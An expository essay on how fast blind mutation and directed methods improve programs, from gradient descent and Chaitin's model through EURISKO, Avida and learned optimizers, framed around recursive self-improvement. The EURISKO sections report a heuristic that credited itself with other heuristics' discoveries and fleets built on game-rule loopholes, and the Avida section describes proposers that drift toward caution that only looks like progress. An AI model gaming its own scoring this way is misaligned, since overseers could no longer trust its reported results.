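Training a language model directs its changes in another way. An automatic procedure called gradient descent measures the model's error with a formula that varies smoothly with the weights. Calculus can therefore give the slope of the error for every weight, which is how much a slight increase in that weight would raise or lower the error. The procedure then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats.

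This is directed mutation with almost no selection. The procedure normally keeps each new set of weights without checking whether it beats the old one, because a step down the slope will probably be an improvement. The saving grows with the number of weights. Finding the slope by blind tests would mean nudging the weights one at a time, which takes a million tests for a model with a million weights. Calculus finds all million slopes together with roughly the computation needed for a few tests. A single random step has an even chance of going downhill, but in a model of that size it typically brings only about a thousandth of the improvement of an equally long step straight down the slope.

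Gradient descent cannot act directly on ordinary code. A program has no intermediate version between one that tests for "less than" and one that tests for "greater than", so there is no slope to follow. Developers can use a program's pass or fail result to adjust the weights of a model that writes programs, but the slopes are then those of the model's weights, not the program. In an agent made up of weights and agent code, gradient descent can therefore improve the weights, but someone or something has to propose and test edits to the agent code.

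### Chaitin's evolving software

The 20-choice problem and gradient descent reveal little about how fast blind mutation could improve programs in general. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin tried to prove something about that speed, and according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Simplicity May Drive Evolution’s Speed* (2018), he wanted to formalise the idea that DNA acts as software.

In the main model of *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* (Chaitin, 2010), an organism is a program that computes a whole number, and a larger number means higher fitness. This goal always leaves room for improvement, because naming very large numbers with a short program takes unlimited ingenuity. The target is the largest number that any program of up to *N* binary digits can compute. A mutation is also a program, which takes the organism as input and produces a changed one. A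 mutation *k* digits long has probability 2⁻ᵏ, so shorter mutations come up more often.

Chaitin compares three ways of reaching the target:

| Method | Mutations tried |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best mutations in the best order | about *N* |
| Random mutations, keeping each improvement | at most about *N*² (log *N*)¹⁺ᵋ |
| Exhaustive search, starting afresh each time | about 2ᴺ |

The symbol ε stands for any small positive number. *On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution* (Martin-Delgado, 2011) summarises the result for cumulative evolution as between *N*² and *N*³, but the formula stays much closer to *N*². These are growth rates, not exact counts. If *N* doubles, the time for design doubles, the time for cumulative evolution rises a little more than fourfold, and the time for exhaustive search is roughly squared. Chaitin's figure for random mutation is only an upper limit,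 and he left open whether random mutation could be as fast as design.

Chaitin's proof turns the search into guessing the binary digits of Ω, the probability that a program written by tossing coins will eventually stop. Anyone who knew the first *N* digits could compute a number close to the target. An organism can carry an estimate of Ω that is too low, and a mutation can add 1/2 to it, or 1/4, or 1/8, and so on. If the new estimate is too high, the organism never finishes its calculation and the test rejects it. Otherwise the test keeps it. A designer who tries these additions in order settles one digit per attempt, so *N* digits take *N* attempts. With random mutation, each addition has to turn up by chance. The mutation for the *k*th digit is short, because it needs little more than the number *k*, so its average wait grows only slightly faster than *k*. Adding those waits gives the figure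 in the table.

Much of the speed comes from the kind of mutation. In earlier versions of the model, mutations changed a few neighbouring digits of the program, and Chaitin could not show that random improvements would accumulate. The later mutations can rewrite the whole organism, and short, systematic rewrites are more likely. These mutations are blind in the sense that nothing checks whether they suit the organism, but they include a short one for every step the proof needs.

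The model also relies on an oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop, which no computer can do in general. Chaitin uses it to compare the fitness of two organisms and to discard mutations that would never finish. He considers the first use fine and the second "questionable". Nobody could run the model as it stands, and because it counts only mutations, it leaves out the enormous time needed to compute such large numbers. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) reports that Felipe Abrahão later proved a similar result, with a limit of about *n*² (log *n*)², for programs with bounded running times. This makes the model more realistic, although the limit is still on the number of mutations and not on the total computing time.

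### Mutations weighted towards simplicity

Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil (2018), in *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution*, built a version that a computer can run. Their designs were square grids of zeros and ones, mostly 8 by 8 or 16 by 16, and the test counted how many entries differed from a target grid. This is the 20-choice problem with partial credit and more choices. One strategy picked among the permitted changes with equal probability. The other was more likely to pick changes that produced a simpler grid, meaning one that a shorter program could generate. They estimated the program's length because no computer can calculate it exactly.

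The weighted strategy had no information about the target, but it did well when the target was simple. The largest speed-up came with the most regular target, a grid representing a network in which every point connects to every other. The advantage shrank as the targets became more complex, and for random targets the weighted strategy was slower than the even one, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorem.

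The most interesting target was a network of protein interactions linked to cancer. Across 50 random starting grids, the even strategy took an average of 1,223 tests and the weighted one took 1,722. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues then restricted each weighted change to a 4-by-4 block of the grid and judged simplicity only within that block. This cut the weighted strategy's average to 979 tests, making it 1.25 times as fast as the even strategy. They argue that living things are modular, so local simplicity should suit them better. But they tried the local version on this network after the whole-grid version had failed, and one network is weak evidence for a claim about biology in general.

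A strong preference can also trap a search. If a simple but wrong pattern appears in the grid, the weighted strategy keeps proposing grids that contain it. A run counted as extinct when it reached a set number of tests, usually 2,500, without an improvement. On one regular target, 45 of 100 weighted runs went extinct until the program began tracking changes it had already rejected.

The comparison also leaves out the computation needed to work out the weights, which the experimenters describe as the most computationally demanding step. One series of runs on the larger grids took more than 12 days on one processor core. A directed proposer is worthwhile only if it uses less computation than the tests it saves would have used. On these grids, a test only compares two lists of digits, so blind mutation would probably have taken less computation overall.

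### The cost of repeating natural evolution

Natural evolution is the only known case in which blind mutation and selection produced general intelligence, so its scale gives some idea of how much search this might take. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examined the argument that fast enough computers could repeat evolution. In estimating the computation required, they counted only nervous systems, reasoning that an engineer with electrical power does not have to reinvent the chemistry of cells.

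Shulman and Bostrom start with 10¹⁹ insects, each with the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiply by ten to cover other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. Simulating one neuron takes between 1 and 10¹⁰ operations a second, depending on the detail. Fitting a billion years of evolution into a one-year run multiplies the computation required by another billion. They give the result as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations a second, and Bostrom repeated this range in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The inputs multiply to 10³⁴ at the low end, so the published lower figure looks about a thousand times too small.

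Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in her 2020 forecast of when transformative AI might arrive. For her "evolution anchor", she assumed that all nervous systems together performed about 10²⁵ operations a second for about 10¹⁶ seconds, or 10⁴¹ operations in total. She used this as a cautious benchmark, since training an AI should not need more computation than evolution did.

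Multiplying Shulman and Bostrom's rates by the roughly 30 million seconds in a year gives totals that can be compared with the largest training runs of 2026. Developers seldom publish the size of their runs, but half a million chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. That is probably a generous estimate for a 2026 run.

| Estimate for repeating evolution | Total operations | Number of such training runs |
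|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, low (as published) | 3 × 10³⁸ | 10¹¹ |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 10¹³ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, low (recalculated) | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 10¹⁴ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 10²⁴ |

An engineer who selected directly for intelligence could avoid much of evolution's work. Evolution did not always favour large brains, because they use energy and take time to mature. Much selection also went into contests between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding this waste could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that nobody has a good basis for choosing among these figures. Saving 25 orders of magnitude would bring even the highest estimate within the range of a 2026 training run, while saving 10 would leave the lowest estimate about seven times too large.

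The amount of computation needed for the test is just as uncertain. Testing a simulated brain on a short series of reasoning problems could take much less computation than simulating a lifetime. It would take more if general intelligence could evolve only in a world as rich as the real one, because a computer would have to simulate that world as well. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would copy nature so closely.

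Language models now do much of what human intelligence does, and training them took less than a ten-trillionth of the compute in Cotra's estimate. Gradient descent explains only part of this saving, because the models also learned from text in which evolved minds had already recorded their discoveries. The estimates are therefore best read as the compute needed to start from nothing. Trying to improve the code of a working agent is a much smaller task for a loop.

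### What the success of evolution proves

Producing intelligence by blind selection may take even more search than evolution did on Earth. Intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, but in both cases anyone who can ask how likely it is lives on a planet where it evolved. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. Evolution's success here therefore doesn't by itself show that success was likely, and if it was unlikely, repeating it reliably would mean simulating many planets.

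How much this weakens the inference depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which is disputed. Under the self-sampling assumption, they should reason as if they were a random draw from all the observers in some group, such as all intelligent beings. Since every member of that group comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, their own existence does not count against the one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ hypothesis. Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, which makes easy evolution overwhelmingly more probable, whatever biologists find. Shulman and Bostrom note that some will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. The same assumption would also make it certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, if there was any chance of this to begin with.

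Those who reject the self-indication assumption have to look at the details of evolutionary history. Abilities that evolved separately outside our own ancestry are good evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve, since our existence didn't require them. Octopuses have memory and use tools, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also became clever independently. These cases suggest that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly intelligent animal is not extraordinarily hard. They are weaker evidence of how hard it was to evolve the first nervous system, which all these animals inherited, or to get from a crow's abilities to a human's.

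The timing of human evolution is another clue to how many hard steps it took to produce intelligence. Robin Hanson compares evolution to a person who has one hour to pick several locks by trial and error. If we hear only about the people who succeed, even a lock that would normally take a million years will have opened within the hour, and the time left at the end tends to be about as long as the time spent on each hard lock. Earth probably had about a billion habitable years left when humans appeared, which suggests a small number of hard steps. Hanson calculated that if there were seven, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as ours. But this method limits only the number of hard steps, not their difficulty, and even one could be almost impossible.

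Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect does not seriously weaken the argument from evolution. But the effect leaves no firm upper limit on the total amount of search needed, so the figures in the table could be too low as well as too high.

### Why programmers do not evolve software

Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, reviewed the best results in evolving software and found no case of anyone evolving a non-trivial program from scratch without human help. He counted a program as non-trivial if an experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. One system, whose creators said it could generate complete programs, took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi" and more than six million to evolve one that printed "I love all humans". That sentence is shorter than Dawkins's line, which took 43 rounds. But Dawkins's program altered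 the text directly, while this system had to alter a program that printed the text, and a small change can break a program.

Yampolskiy considers several explanations, including incompetent programmers, unrealistic environments and a mistake in Darwin's theory. He settles on a lack of computing power and on the nature of programs, because working programs are scattered through an enormous space, often with no path of small improvements between them. To show how much computing is needed, he cites Shulman and Bostrom's figures and Matt Mahoney's estimate that human evolution took about 10⁵⁰ operations, counting DNA copying and protein building.

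He concludes that genetic programming will be a product of artificial intelligence, not its cause, because only a general AI could create a fitness test intelligent enough to evolve software. He challenges researchers to prove him wrong by evolving a non-trivial program from scratch.

The paper led to a long argument on the web forum Peaceful Science, in a thread with the same title, *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* One participant objected that Yampolskiy had used Shulman and Bostrom's numbers but left out their warnings. The number of possible designs is little help in estimating how many tests a search needs unless one also knows how scores vary across the designs, which in nature is constrained by physics and chemistry. This is right, and the 20-choice problem shows how large the error can be, since searching the same million combinations can take a million tests or 130. The computation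 needed to evolve human beings is also almost no guide to the computation needed to evolve a program that a person could write in an hour.

These objections weaken Yampolskiy's explanation more than his observation. Nobody in the thread produced a counterexample that met his conditions. But the conditions are stricter than self-improvement requires, because a self-improving system starts from a working program and only has to improve it. Other participants questioned the ban on human help. In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, a participant who had managed software projects pointed out that modern teams work in short cycles of change, automatic testing and user feedback, much as evolution does. Another argued that software does evolve if its environment includes the people who write it, and suggested reproducing this without people by combining a genetic algorithm with agents given knowledge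 of particular kinds of coding task but not of the overall goal. Language models have since made such agents possible.

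## What did evolved and self-modifying programs achieve before language models?

In the summer of 1957 Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student, used an IBM computer in Poughkeepsie, New York, to find out whether a program could improve through repeated alteration and testing. Others had thought of the idea before him, but he was among the first to publish a detailed test. *Digital Genesis* (2015) reports that people arrived at the idea of digital evolution independently as many as ten times during the 1940s and 1950s. Turing tried to educate a "child machine" of his own, but thought his teaching method "too unorthodox" for the experiment to count as a success.

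### Friedberg's learning machine

Friedberg simulated a very simple computer called Herman, whose programs had exactly 64 instructions. A part called the Teacher set a task and checked the result, and a part called the Learner altered the program. One task was to read two binary digits from memory and write their AND, which is 1 only if both digits are 1, in a given place. For each of the 64 locations in the program, the Learner kept one instruction in use and another in reserve. It tried many combinations and favored, at each location, the instruction that most often went with a successful result. It occasionally replaced an instruction with a random new one.

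Friedberg's machine learned a few extremely simple tasks, but it took about 1,000 times as long as drawing complete programs at random. "I am not satisfied by the way it came about," Friedberg said of this success in The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*.

The Learner failed partly because of how it assigned credit. An instruction that copies a digit to a new place is useful only if a later instruction reads the copy, so its average record across many programs is a poor measure of its value. Another cause was the size of the steps. Changing one instruction in a failing program usually produces another failing program, which leaves selection with no improvement to keep. On the AND task, a high score can also be misleading, because a program that always writes 0 is right for three of the four possible inputs.

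Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in *A Learning Machine*, tried to improve the method. After several changes, and with some useful instructions supplied in advance, the machine was only slightly worse than chance. They compared it with machines that had no scoring mechanism and concluded that grading individual instructions can help. But most of their changes made the search take larger steps, and so made it more like random drawing, which was already the better method. The improvement may therefore have come from the larger steps rather than the grading. Their clearest success came from splitting a problem into parts and solving the easier parts first, which did not depend on the grading.

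Only the 64 instructions could change in these experiments, while Friedberg's rules for proposing and grading them stayed fixed. Genetic programming, which spread in the 1980s and 1990s, replaced his method. It usually stores each program as a tree of nested expressions and exchanges whole branches between programs, so the altered programs still run. It solved much harder problems than Friedberg's machine, but *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* points out that most versions did not allow loops or recursion (a procedure that calls itself), which are a main reason to search among programs. Random search also remained competitive. *Symbolic regression by uniform random global search* (2019) cites a project on automatic software repair in which random search outperformed genetic programming in 23 of 24 cases.

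### Fogel's automata and Lenat's plausible mutation

The engineer Lawrence Fogel avoided broken programs by evolving finite-state machines, which are simpler. Each machine has a few internal states and a table that gives, for each state and input symbol, an output and the next state. Any complete table is a working machine, so a mutation cannot make it crash. Fogel's program could mutate a machine by changing an output, a next state or the starting state, or by adding or deleting a state. It scored each machine on how well it predicted the next symbol in a sequence, kept the better half of the parents and offspring, and repeated the process. Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh described the work in the 1966 book *Artificial Intelligence through Simulated Evolution*.

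In one test, the sequence marked each whole number as prime or not prime. Evolution settled on a machine with a single state that always predicted "not prime", which is right for 82% of the numbers up to 700. When Fogel gave more credit for predicting the rarer symbol, the machines began to treat multiples of 2 and 3 as not prime. Blind mutation produced this progress, but a machine with a few states can capture only simple regularities. The program also never changed its kinds of mutation or their frequencies, however long it ran.

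Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, thought the fault lay in proposing changes at random. In his manuscript *The Plausible Mutation of DNA* (1978), and in a longer version from 1980, he suggested that natural evolution had moved beyond purely random change, and that DNA might have come to contain something like heuristics, or rules of thumb, about which changes go well together. The lesson for programmers was to move from blind to directed mutation by replacing "random generate and test" with "plausible generate and test".

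Lenat tried the idea on simulated animals, using his program EURISKO, which learned heuristics from its own results. When two changes tended to appear together in improved animals, the program made a rule that future mutations should combine them more often. One such pair was weaker defense in combat and greater sensitivity to nearby predators. With these rules, a single generation could produce an animal with thicker, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* that the simulated evolution "progressed almost not at all" with random mutation and quite rapidly with the rules.

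This comparison is close to the frozen-copy test, because the program had learned the rules from earlier rounds and the run with random mutations shows what it could do without them. But Lenat gives no figures for either run. He also says nobody knows whether the "radical hypothesis" is true of living things.

### How EURISKO changed its own heuristics

EURISKO grew out of AM (Automated Mathematician), a program Lenat finished in 1976. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, such as looking at extreme examples of an interesting concept. It rediscovered the natural numbers, arithmetic, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. After its first 200 or so discoveries, it began to define unproductive concepts, such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of good concepts among its proposals fell from 62.5%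 to less than 10%, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984).

Lenat eventually traced both the success and the failure to the programming language LISP. AM stored the definition of each concept as a piece of LISP code and made new concepts by editing that code. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the code for "a set whose members are all sets" gives "a list whose members are all lists", which is also a sensible concept. LISP has close ties to mathematics, so many useful mathematical concepts can be written as short LISP expressions, and a small edit to one often gives another. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the same edits seldom produced anything useful.

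AM could invent concepts but not heuristics, so when it moved on from sets to numbers, its heuristics for sets were no longer adequate. Lenat tried to fix this by treating heuristics as concepts and letting the program edit them too. Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, and each part was often more than a page of LISP. At first, edits to the heuristics almost always produced rules that were useless or worse.

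The solution took about six years to find. In EURISKO, a heuristic is a "unit", a record with dozens of named slots. Some slots hold particular kinds of condition or action, while others record who or what created the heuristic, how often it has worked, and its worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Lenat found the slots by looking for code that many heuristics had in common. For example, many ended by printing something, so he added a slot for final printing, and each heuristic then had to specify only the details. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the old editing operations began to produce valuable heuristics again.

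Lenat had directed the mutations by redesigning what they acted on, while hardly changing the edits. The same edit is much more likely to improve a three-line entry with a known purpose and format than a page of code, because there are fewer ways for it to go wrong. EURISKO also did a small part of the redesign, defining about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. For example, when the slot for the parts of an electronic device became overcrowded, it made separate slots for gates, wires and other components.

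EURISKO used the same heuristics on ordinary concepts and on other heuristics. In one episode Lenat describes, a heuristic numbered H12 had often succeeded, and another heuristic was to try generalizing anything that had. EURISKO therefore made a copy of H12 with the AND between two conditions changed to OR. The copy's conditions were met much more often, but it was useful no more often than H12, so EURISKO deleted it. It then wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, and another prohibited changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these were likely to be too sweeping, so EURISKO gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded how it performed. The rule about AND and OR survived, as did a variant of one other.

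This is recursive in form, because a failed change to the proposer led to a rule about how to change the proposer. It was also rare and slow. Testing a heuristic took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept. In mathematics, EURISKO considered about a thousand new concepts over 500 hours and found 200 of them interesting. Only 11 were valuable new heuristics and 7 were useful new kinds of slot. None of the new heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. One of the better ones was that if a program will need the inverse of a function even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it.

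### The Traveller fleets

EURISKO's best-known results came from a war game, Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Each ship has about 50 design parameters, a fleet can contain up to 100 ships, and the game's rules fill more than a hundred pages. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand, along with a reasonable starting fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO then simulated battles between altered fleets and looked for rules that explained why the winner won. Its mutations were random at first, but these rules soon began to guide them. This took 1,300 hours of computing and, by Johnson's account, about 10,000 simulated battles.

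The game's designers had made their own computer model, which convinced them that the best fleet had about 20 giant ships. Most players brought something like that to the national tournament in 1981. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons in place of one huge gun. Lenat gives the course of a typical battle:

| Exchanges of fire | EURISKO's ships left | Opponent's ships left |
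|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 20 |
| 1 | 81 | 15 |
| 2 | 70 | 11 |
| 4 | 46 | 1 |

EURISKO's fleet won the tournament, and most opponents surrendered early. The fleet included a tiny, agile ship that almost nothing could hit. EURISKO had found the value of this design by accident, when a lifeboat survived round after round in a simulated battle that its side had otherwise lost.

These discoveries were mostly loopholes. Under the rules, damage to a crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and had no effect. Lenat accepts that little of this would apply to real ships, and thinks the program's lack of common sense was an advantage in a game people had barely explored.

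The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a fleet of fast, unarmored ships. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules came out only about a week before the tournament, which would not have been enough time to find a winning design in the first year. One heuristic that carried over was that the best choice is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. The quick second win is the best evidence that EURISKO's earlier gains sped up its later ones. But the comparison is not controlled, because Lenat had also learned about the game by then and did not run the 1982 search without the old heuristics. He withdrew after the organizers said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

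It is unclear how much of the credit belongs to the program. Lenat went through its results after every 12 hours or so of running time, removing heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and EURISKO 40%, and said neither could have won alone. He also says that the program came up with all the innovative designs, and that he mainly saved it from wasting time on bad rules. Lenat was therefore part of the selection process, and *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* calls his system a "human-assisted self-improver".

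### Where EURISKO stopped

Lenat also gave EURISKO units for 200 common LISP functions and for about half of its own functions. EURISKO found that one test for equality, EQ, was a faster and stricter version of another, EQUAL, and began to swap one for the other in its own code. Most of these changes were useless or introduced bugs, but a few improved the program. Lenat compares a large program to a structure in unstable equilibrium, where almost any random disturbance causes an error. EURISKO could edit programs successfully only when they were already written as units.

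The control code mattered most for self-improvement. It chose what to work on, which heuristics to apply and how to review the outcome. Lenat had put this code into units as well, so that EURISKO could rewrite it. Every attempt introduced bugs, which he blamed on the program's limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works. He also had to prevent EURISKO from modifying a small core of code, after one heuristic began crediting itself with other heuristics' discoveries. In another run, EURISKO produced a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted, but by luck this heuristic was one of the first it deleted.

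EURISKO could therefore change its concepts, its heuristics and some of the slots that described them, but its control code stayed fixed and Lenat continued to supervise it. Outside its best domains, circuit design and Traveller, it found little that was both new and valuable. Even in circuit design, only about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. In 1984 Lenat turned to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand.

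Agents built on language models have since taken program editing further. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) names two: STOP, which applies a code-improving program to its own source, and the Darwin Gödel Machine. Such agents can make working edits to ordinary code without anyone first dividing it into slots.

### Evolving the evolver

In his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning*, the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (1987) applied genetic programming to itself. The thesis lists EURISKO among its keywords, but its method is more general. Programs at the bottom level try to solve a problem. Programs at the second level alter those programs, and their fitness depends on how good the altered versions are. Programs at the third level alter the second-level programs, and so on without limit. Schmidhuber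 argues that no small set of algorithms can capture the essence of learning, and that learning needs many strategies for different circumstances. A programmer should therefore not fix the strategy in advance.

Schmidhuber (2017) calls this the "first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI". It was much stronger as a design than as a working method, because each added level multiplies the testing required. If a fair trial of an alterer takes 100 altered programs, a fair trial of something that alters alterers takes 100 alterers, and therefore 10,000 programs, and the next level takes a million. The bottom level also needs a fixed test, and a person has to write the first programs at every level.

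Schmidhuber's later work dropped the separate levels. *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* describes a working system that can change its own search strategy during a single continuous run, and that includes the time spent on learning when it evaluates a strategy. This addresses a weakness of the 1987 design, in which a strategy could look good simply because the evaluation ignored the computation it used.

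### Mutation rates that evolve with the solution

A much cheaper method lets evolution adjust only the size of the mutations. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed it in Germany in the 1960s and 1970s, for designs made up of continuous numbers, such as the angles of a pipe. Rechenberg's version was a simple rule: if more than a fifth of recent mutations have been improvements, make the steps larger, and if fewer have, make them smaller. Schwefel stored the step size inside each design and let it mutate too. The program first multiplies the parent's step size σ by a random factor close to 1, then uses the new value σ′ to alter the design *x*:

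*x*′ = *x* + σ′*z*,

where *z* is a list of random numbers, one for each number in the design. The fitness test scores only *x*′, but a good design passes on the step size that produced it. Useful step sizes therefore spread without any separate tests, which avoids the expense of Schmidhuber's levels.

Shrinking the steps helps as a design nears the best one, because a step can bring it closer only if the step is shorter than twice the remaining distance. With steps of length 1, progress ends once that distance falls below a half. Steps that shrink with the distance can keep making progress until the computer runs out of decimal places.

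The proposer in this method improves only by adjusting its step size. It still chooses directions at random, and it stops improving once the step size suits the problem. Its successor, CMA-ES, which Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier developed in the 1990s, also learns which numbers should change together, much like EURISKO's rules about fur and fat. Engineers still use it when they cannot calculate slopes. But CMA-ES's learning rule does not evolve, so the recursion again stops after one level.

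### Avida

Avida is a computer world of short programs that copy themselves and compete for processor time. Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami used it in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003) to test whether blind mutation can produce a complex ability. They started each population with a 50-instruction program that could only copy itself. The target was EQU, a function that compares two binary numbers and writes 1 wherever their digits agree. The only logical instruction available was NAND, which gives 0 if both digits are 1 and otherwise gives 1. The shortest program the team could write for EQU used 19 instructions, so finding it in one step was practically impossible.

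The experimenters rewarded eight simpler functions as well as EQU. Performing one of the easiest doubled a program's processor time, while performing EQU multiplied it by 32. With these rewards, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When the experimenters rewarded only EQU, none of another 50 populations evolved it, even though these populations went through more distinct programs on average. Partial credit helped these working programs evolve, as it did in the example of the row of switches.

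In one population that the team traced in full, 111 steps led from the ancestor to the first program that could perform EQU, and 18 of those steps made the program less fit than its parent. One of these harmful mutations came just before EQU appeared and was necessary for it. A loop that kept only improvements would have rejected that mutation.

Mutations could change any part of an Avida program, including the code that copied it, but not the instruction set, the rate of copying errors or the list of rewards. The list included no function harder than EQU, so beyond that point selection could favor only faster copying. Researchers still use Avida to study evolution, but language models now write programs that compute functions like EQU on request.

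Experiments in Avida also exposed a problem with evolving mutation rates. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates* (2008), Jeff Clune and colleagues first found the fixed rate that gave the highest long-term fitness, then let the rate evolve. When improvement came by small, steady steps, the rate evolved to nearly the best value. When populations had to pass through worse designs to reach better ones, it settled far below the best value. Most mutations are harmful, so programs that mutate less have healthier offspring, and selection favors them before the rare, valuable mutations arrive. The same could happen to any proposer judged by its immediate results. It would become more cautious, and a larger share of its proposals would help, which would look like progress.

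### Programs that build their own offspring

In Avida, the copying code could evolve, but new variation came almost entirely from copying errors that the experimenters controlled. Lee Spector, a computer scientist at Hampshire College, wanted programs to control variation as well. In his approach, which he called autoconstructive evolution, each program tries to solve a given problem and also constructs its own offspring.

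Spector designed a language called Push for programs that make their own children. A Push program keeps each type of data on its own stack, a pile from which it takes the top item, and program code is one of the types. Whatever code is on the code stack when the program finishes becomes its child. A program can therefore copy itself with small changes, combine itself with parts of another program, or use some method that no person has designed. It inherits its method of reproduction along with its method of solving the problem, so a lineage with a better way of making children should eventually have better children.

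Many programs produced only copies of themselves or children that did not work, so Spector's systems needed rules that made offspring differ from their parents. The ways programs made their offspring changed substantially over a run, but these changes were not necessarily improvements. In *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction* (2016), Spector and colleagues acknowledged that earlier versions had not solved hard problems, and described a new version that could solve at least some.

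People still chose the problem, the test, the language and the rule about differences. Autoconstruction did not become the usual way to evolve programs, even in Push. In 2018 Spector, Thomas Helmuth and Nicholas McPhee got better results than older methods had by using a very simple operator that adds instructions at random places and deletes others. The operator was blind and designed by a person. Evolving a proposer is of little use if finding a good one takes longer than writing an adequate one by hand.

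### Evolving learning algorithms

In practice, evolution worked best when people designed a program's structure and left only its numbers to evolve. In *Genetic Algorithms for Evolving Computer Chess Programs* (2017), David, van den Herik and colleagues started a chess program with random values for the parameters it used to judge positions and decide which moves to examine. They first evolved it to imitate the choices of human grandmasters, then let the evolved versions compete with one another, and used sets of tactical puzzles to evolve its search. The evolved program outperformed one that had twice been world computer chess champion. But only the numbers could change, so evolution could not discover a new way to play. Chess programs that train neural networks by gradient descent have since overtaken it.

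Other researchers tried to evolve the learning procedure itself. *Dynamical transitions in the evolution of learning algorithms by selection* describes using genetic programming to find learning rules for the perceptron, a single artificial neuron simple enough that mathematicians can calculate how well the best rule would do. The work also showed that a program's score does not fully measure its value, because two programs that compute exactly the same numbers can differ in how likely they are to produce successful descendants.

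AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google published in 2020, was a much larger attempt. Each candidate program had three functions, which set up its memory, made predictions and learned from examples. All three began empty. Mutations could insert or remove an instruction, change what an instruction acted on, or replace a whole function with random code. The available instructions were about 65 basic mathematical operations, none of which referred to neural networks or gradient descent. Even for trivial tasks, as few as one in 10¹² possible programs were good, but the system could test up to 10,000 candidates a second on each processor core.

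Evolution rediscovered linear models and then small neural networks that learned by gradient descent. It then found refinements that researchers also use, such as adding noise to the inputs and averaging the weights over time. When telling apart two kinds of small image, the best evolved program scored 84.1%, compared with 82.2% for a standard two-layer neural network and 77.7% for a linear model.

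So blind mutation can find gradient descent, a far more efficient method of improvement. But AutoML-Zero ran a fixed loop, and kept mutating programs at random instead of using gradient descent to improve its own search. The programs it found also fell well short of modern practice, training small networks on small images. When Google researchers returned to the problem in 2023, they started from AdamW, a widely used procedure for training neural networks, instead of an empty program. Their search produced Lion, a simpler procedure that others have used to train large models.

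### Optimizers that train one another

The clearest case of feedback in this period came from learned optimizers. An optimizer is the procedure that sets how far to move each weight of a neural network once the gradient is known. People usually write optimizers by hand, but an optimizer can also be a small neural network. That network must itself be trained, and until 2021 its training depended at some stage on a hand-written optimizer.

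In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (2021), Luke Metz and colleagues trained learned optimizers without a hand-written one. They began with a population of learned optimizers with random weights and used these to train one another. Occasionally, a selection step copied better members of the population over worse ones. Progress was slow at first because random optimizers are very bad at training anything, but it sped up as they became better at training the population.

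This fits the modest definition of recursive self-improvement better than anything else before language models. The optimizers were being improved, and they also did much of the improving. A frozen copy of the early population would have kept training slowly, so the later speed must have come from improvements in the optimizers. They were still far from general AI, since they could only adjust numbers.

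The feedback had narrow limits because Metz and colleagues fixed the structure of the optimizers, the training tasks and the rules for copying. The population could only approach the best weights for that structure on those tasks. Acceleration is also easiest from a random start, when almost any change helps.

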